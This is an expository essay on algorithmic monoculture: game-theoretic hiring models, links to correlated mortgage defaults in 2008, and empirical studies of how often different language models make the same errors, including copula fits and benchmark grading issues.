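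The theorem requires two conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan call one of them a preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the first and second candidates in π. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

When the two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is still better on average than the second choice. So after one firm has hired its favourite, the other does better with a new ranking than with the next name on the same list. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are then more likely to be left.

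If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own judgment is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms' hires would be worth more in total if neither adopted it. This result is related to Braess's paradox, in which building a new road can slow down everyone's journey.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own judgment. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm does better using its own judgment, because it gains from an independent opinion. The proof then improves the algorithm until the firm does equally well with either against that rival. But a firm using its own judgment would do better if its rival did the same, because the competition would be weaker. Two firms without the algorithm therefore do better than two firms with it. A further tiny improvement gives each firm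 a definite reason to adopt the algorithm but leaves most of that advantage in place.

### A worked example

Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's weight by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for the firms' own judgment. The six possible orders have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 2.625, so the correct order has a probability of 1/2.625, or 38%. The best candidate comes first 57.1% of the time. The factor is 0.465 for the algorithm, which puts the best candidate first 59.5% of the time.

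The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgment | 2.2415 | 2.2305 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.2722 | 2.2331 |

The algorithm gives the higher figure in both columns, so both firms adopt it. The total value hired then falls to 4.466, from 4.483 when both firms relied on their own judgment. The first hire improves from 2.429 to 2.466 on average, but the second falls from 2.054 to 2.000 because the second firm now takes the next name on the same list. The chance that both firms miss the best candidate rises from 11.6% to 12.9%.

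The loss is only 0.4%, and it occurs only if the algorithm is slightly better than the firms' own judgment. Firms that share the algorithm make better hires than independent firms if the factor is below about 0.45. If the factor is above about 0.468, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better not to adopt it.

Some of the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. One is about 4%, and in another example, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Their conditions always hold in the Mallows model but not in every model of ranking. In one standard alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another case, with fifteen candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

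### How much a shared algorithm can cost

The effect can be much larger with many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) analyses a market in which each firm scores every applicant, and an applicant gets a job if at least one score is above a common cutoff. When firms score independently, only an applicant's highest score matters. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of a great many errors is nearly the same for everyone, so the applicants with the highest top scores are also the best. As the number of firms grows, the market therefore hires almost exactly the right people, even if each firm judges badly. If the firms all use the same algorithm, adding more firms does not correct its mistakes.

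The shape of the error distribution matters here, as it does for defaults. In later work, Peng and Garg showed that the result reverses if errors have heavy tails. A single score that is far too high can then get anyone hired, and with enough firms, hiring becomes random. They also found that applicants are better off on average under a shared algorithm, because anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can choose their favourite. Strong applicants who are scored too low are worse off, because every firm uses the same score.

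Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm shares the algorithm with one where none does. When firms can choose, the damage is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) proves that the best achievable total value is at most twice what firms get when each chooses its source of advice in its own interest. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The bound holds for any number of firms and sources, provided that no candidate has negative value and that each source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever they appear in the ranking.

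They find this reassuring, but a factor of 2 means that half the value could be lost, and they constructed a case in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to half. In that case, only two candidates have any value to the firms, and one is worth slightly more than the other. One algorithm always finds the better of the two and ranks everyone else at random, while another reliably puts both near the top. Every firm chooses the first algorithm, so the other valuable candidate almost always goes unhired. The bound also gets weaker if the advice is biased. If a source of advice can be twice as likely to rank a pair of candidates wrongly as correctly, the bound rises from 2 to 5, and with no limit on bias the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

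Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that most objections to monoculture are weak, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem. The most common objection is that people the algorithm ranks low will be shut out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether firms share an algorithm or judge independently. Even when firms judge independently, a person can be every firm's second choice and still be unemployed.

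They take more seriously the objection that one algorithm uses less information than many. A shared algorithm may also stop exploring, because if a good option has an unlucky start, everyone stops trying it. They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgments of all the separate ones. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, the ensemble made the best hires, with independent firms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further back. They admit that an ensemble may be impractical because someone would first have to collect every firm's judgments.

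An ensemble also removes only the errors that differ between its members. Averaging the correlations that S&P and Moody's assumed would have given a figure as far off as either.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the harm, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks. This is plausible for hiring, where a firm benefits from a good employee whatever its rivals believe. Competition did not limit the harm with CDOs, because a better model was little use to a bank as long as other banks kept using the old one.

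### The missing shock

None of these hiring models includes the common shock that a comparison with 2008 requires. In the two-firm model, both firms suffer when the shared ranking is wrong, but the algorithm is equally accurate every time they use it. Peng and Garg, like Hedden and Raghavan in their hiring simulations, give each candidate a separate random error. With many candidates these errors largely cancel out, so the algorithm's overall accuracy hardly varies from year to year. The bound of 2 can account for biased advice but not a sudden change that makes good advice bad.

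These results also measure success by an average, which does not capture the danger of correlated defaults. In the example of the hundred loans, correlation left the average loss unchanged but determined whether the top tranche was at risk. In the hiring models, firms cannot go bankrupt, and one firm's bad hire does not cause losses at another.

Models of financial markets offer a closer comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models investors who receive correlated signals from AI and whose trades move the prices the AI predicts. People also lose skill as they depend on AI, so a market that has become a monoculture cannot easily return to human judgment. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models AI wealth advisers that share market data and risk models. Their combined trades move prices, which feed into the next risk check, so a fall in prices can set off sales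 that lower prices further. Something similar happened to hedge funds in May 2005.

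## Whether AI models fail together

How far these arguments apply to AI depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that as more systems share data or models, each person will more often get the same result from all of them. In their tests, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a model did so only sometimes. Researchers have since measured the shared errors of large language models directly.

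### Three measures of shared failure

The most common measure is pairwise error correlation, which compares two models' mistakes over a set of questions. It is 1 if both get the same questions wrong, and 0 if knowing one model's mistakes doesn't help predict the other's.

The effective number of independent models turns this correlation into a head count. If N models have the same correlation ρ between every pair, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent models would:

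N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

For ten models with a correlation of 0.7, this number is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more models barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. It is the closest of these measures to the risk of a top tranche, which loses money only if a great many loans default at once. It also limits the gain from combining models, since a vote can't pick a right answer that no model gave.

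Pairwise correlation does not determine the all-wrong rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example with three models. Each is wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. The pairwise correlation is therefore zero, and the formula above gives a count of three independent models. If the models really were independent, the all-wrong rate would be 12.5%. But the rate could be zero, if exactly two models fail on three quarters of the questions and none fails on the rest. It could also be 25%, if exactly one model fails on three quarters of the questions and all three fail on the rest.

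### How alike the errors are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models come from three different companies, but the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people.

Part of the correlation comes from the way Spiro measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters after the release of ChatGPT, but the test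 had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

Copies of a single model tend to make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet in a prediction market on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With 5 to 40 copies, that effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The errors were probably more alike than usual because the questions were designed around misconceptions.

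Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers push a model toward the kinds of answers graders prefer. They compared two sizes of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The step also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%.

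The trading study *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found a similar link between models' ability and how alike they behave. The researchers gave seven models 64 market situations that differed in price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how strongly the remainder correlated between models. Pairs of models that did better on general tests of ability had higher correlations. Coming from the same company had no detectable effect. Because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

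The researchers then simulated markets in which one family of models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the models' share of the market grew. In another version, every model received commentary claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When the models made up the whole market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The false commentary is the kind of common shock that the hiring models lack. But because every model received the same commentary and no market contained more than one family of models, the experiment cannot show whether a mixture would have coped better.

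Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Votes among AI judges, which grade other models' answers, have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

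Some apparent similarity between models is an artefact of the test. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined the errors of 24 models for patterns that differences in overall skill don't explain. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models will fail together without testing them on every task. They used file-compression software to measure how different two models' writing is, because texts that contain the same patterns take up less space when compressed together. They compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, correcting for how often each character appeared. On all ten benchmarks they used, pairs of models whose writing differed more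 were less likely to share wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after allowing for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. This is weak, explaining about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks, but similarity of meaning on its own predicted almost nothing.

### Fitting the copula to AI errors

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, February 2026) applies the Gaussian copula to AI errors, citing Li's paper. It uses the same equation Vasicek used for companies. A hidden score replaces the company's asset value, and an AI model answers wrongly if its score falls below a cutoff. The common factor is the difficulty of the question instead of the state of the economy.

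If all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, combining more of them cannot push the error rate below a floor of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where ε is the error rate of a single model. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.55, the floor is 12.8%, however many models there are and however cleverly someone combines their answers.

Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to twelve models' answers to 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. They then compared how many models were wrong at once in the real data and in simulations from the copula. The two distributions matched closely, and the researchers concluded that the copula was a suitable model of AI errors.

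Chen came to the opposite conclusion in June 2026, using 67 models from 21 providers and 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that are not multiple-choice. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, about twice as many as any of three fitted copulas predicted.

| | All-wrong rate | Problems out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.2% | 17 |
| Gaussian copula, one correlation for all pairs | 2.1% | about 7 |
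| Gaussian copula, a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% | about 8 |
| Clayton copula | 2.6% | about 9 |

The Gaussian copula gives each model some independent chance of answering a question correctly, however hard the question is. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one model will be right, so the predicted all-wrong rate falls toward zero. But a real set of questions may include some that every model fails, however many models there are, and pairwise correlations cannot distinguish these from questions that are merely hard. When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the single-correlation copula accurately predicted the all-wrong rate for groups of two, but the observed rate for the full set was 2.5 times the prediction. Turkmen and colleagues may have found a good fit because they used only twelve models. Their yes-or-no format also makes it more likely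 that at least one model guesses correctly.

The Clayton copula has tail dependence, which the Gaussian copula lacks. If this lack were the main problem, the Clayton copula should have come close to 5.2%. It did only slightly better than the Gaussian, because it also leaves each model an independent chance of being right. So the lack of tail dependence, the best-known complaint about Li's formula, does not explain most of the gap here.

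The gap resembles the correlation skew in CDO prices. Pairs of models imply an average correlation of 0.78, but the single-correlation copula needs 0.89 to reproduce the observed rate at which all the models are wrong, much as top tranches needed a higher correlation than middle ones. Unlike the skew, which came from market prices, this gap comes from Chen's counts of failures.

An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the gap at 32 times instead of 2.5 because it treated the correlation between the models' right and wrong marks, 0.53, as the correlation between their hidden scores. CreditMetrics distinguishes default correlation from asset correlation in the same way. Even the corrected comparison with separate correlations slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 2,211 fitted correlations were not mathematically consistent with one another, and making them consistent lowered their average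 to 0.74.

### Whether the extra failures are real

All the models were wrong on only 17 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The excess over the copulas' predictions is only about eight to ten problems, which faulty answer keys or an overly strict grader could account for.

Chen's grading is suspect. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, but Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists scores of about 94% to 95% for four of those models. One of the four, GPT-5 mini, missed about 26 of the 500 problems. If both tests drew on the same 500, it should have scored about 92% on Chen's 330 even if they included all 26 it missed. Chen's grader may have rejected correct answers, or the models may have had less room to reason before their answers were cut off.

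Graders that follow fixed rules often make this kind of mistake, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which such a grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers but never accepted a wrong one. If the official answer is in an unusual format, the grader may reject every model's answer to that problem.

The official answer may also be wrong. *ASyMOB* (2025) reports labelling and formatting error rates of up to 5% to 10% in existing mathematics benchmarks, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found wrong labels in fifteen benchmarks in mathematics and other subjects. In one case from *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), the official answer was 4884, but two models found the correct answer, 49894, in 14 of 16 attempts.

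By contrast, *Physics* (2025) checked 122 problems to which two models had given the same supposedly wrong answer, and confirmed an error in the answer key for only 6. But both models were from the Qwen family, and a problem that 67 models fail is more likely to have a bad key than one that two related models fail. Checking the 17 problems by hand would settle the matter. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts do this kind of check on physics benchmarks, sorting apparent failures into errors by the model, the grader and the benchmark.

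Chen did guard against faulty answer keys in a smaller programming test, by keeping only problems whose official solution passed the grader. On 5 of the 63 problems, all 18 models failed. That is 3.1 times as many as the single-correlation copula predicted. It is only 1.7 times as many as the copula with separate correlations predicted, and five problems are too few to establish a gap of that size.

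How often models fail together clearly depends on the form of the question. When 18 models had to write their own answers to 79 graduate-level science questions, there were 10 that none of them got right. When the same questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right, probably in part because some models guessed correctly. A panel of five AI judges graded the written answers, and the share of questions that every model got wrong depended heavily on how strict the panel was. It was 3.8% if an answer needed only one judge's approval and 24.1% if it needed all five. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore hide joint failures that would appear in ordinary use, but the size of the problem is still very uncertain.

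### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

The simplest remedy is to use models from different companies. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. In a group of ten, using different families raises the effective number from 1.4 to 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Varying how randomly the copies chose their words lowered the correlation about as much, but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points.

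Combining different models can give worse results if some are much weaker than others. Chen tested every group of three from a pool of fifteen models. On average, a majority vote scored lower than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard benchmark and 2 points on an easier mix of questions. Among models of similar quality, a group of three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points.

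Another approach is to choose models by how much their errors overlap. Turkmen and colleagues built groups one model at a time, adding whichever contributed the most new information about the right answer. Their best group of five was wrong on 16.3% of the medical questions, compared with 17.0% for the best result from picking the most accurate models. The gain is small, and the method requires questions with known answers. The compression measure does not, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that are far apart on that measure makes a group more reliable.

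Regulators could audit groups of models as well as individual ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* proposes this but has not tried it. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets should track the effective number of independent forecasters. This would help against too many copies of one model but would miss joint failures like those in the three-model example. Chen provides a tool that estimates the all-wrong rate from a sample of graded questions. For 67 models that all failed the same 17 of 330 questions, it implies that no way of choosing among their answers could be more than about 97% accurate. The estimate holds only if future questions resemble the sample, which is least likely in a crisis.

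Developers might also train models to fail on different cases. The theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how to produce several accurate models from one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same person. Jon Kleinberg also co-wrote the 2021 theorem on monoculture.

Whether AI models fail together depends on why they fail. Training involves random choices, and if a failure comes from those, retraining on the same data with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that every model fails then shrinks exponentially with the number of models, provided that the training method usually produces the same model from different samples of data when the random choices are the same.

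If a failure comes from a gap in the data, retraining does not help. If a small group of qualified applicants happens to be missing from the shared dataset, every model may reject them, even if all the models are accurate overall. The rating agencies' mortgage records similarly included no nationwide fall in house prices. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the only solution is more data. The amount needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance of joint failure, so reducing that chance from 1% to 0.01% takes about twice as much data. The proofs cover systems that make yes-or-no decisions, and the researchers did not test the methods on language models.
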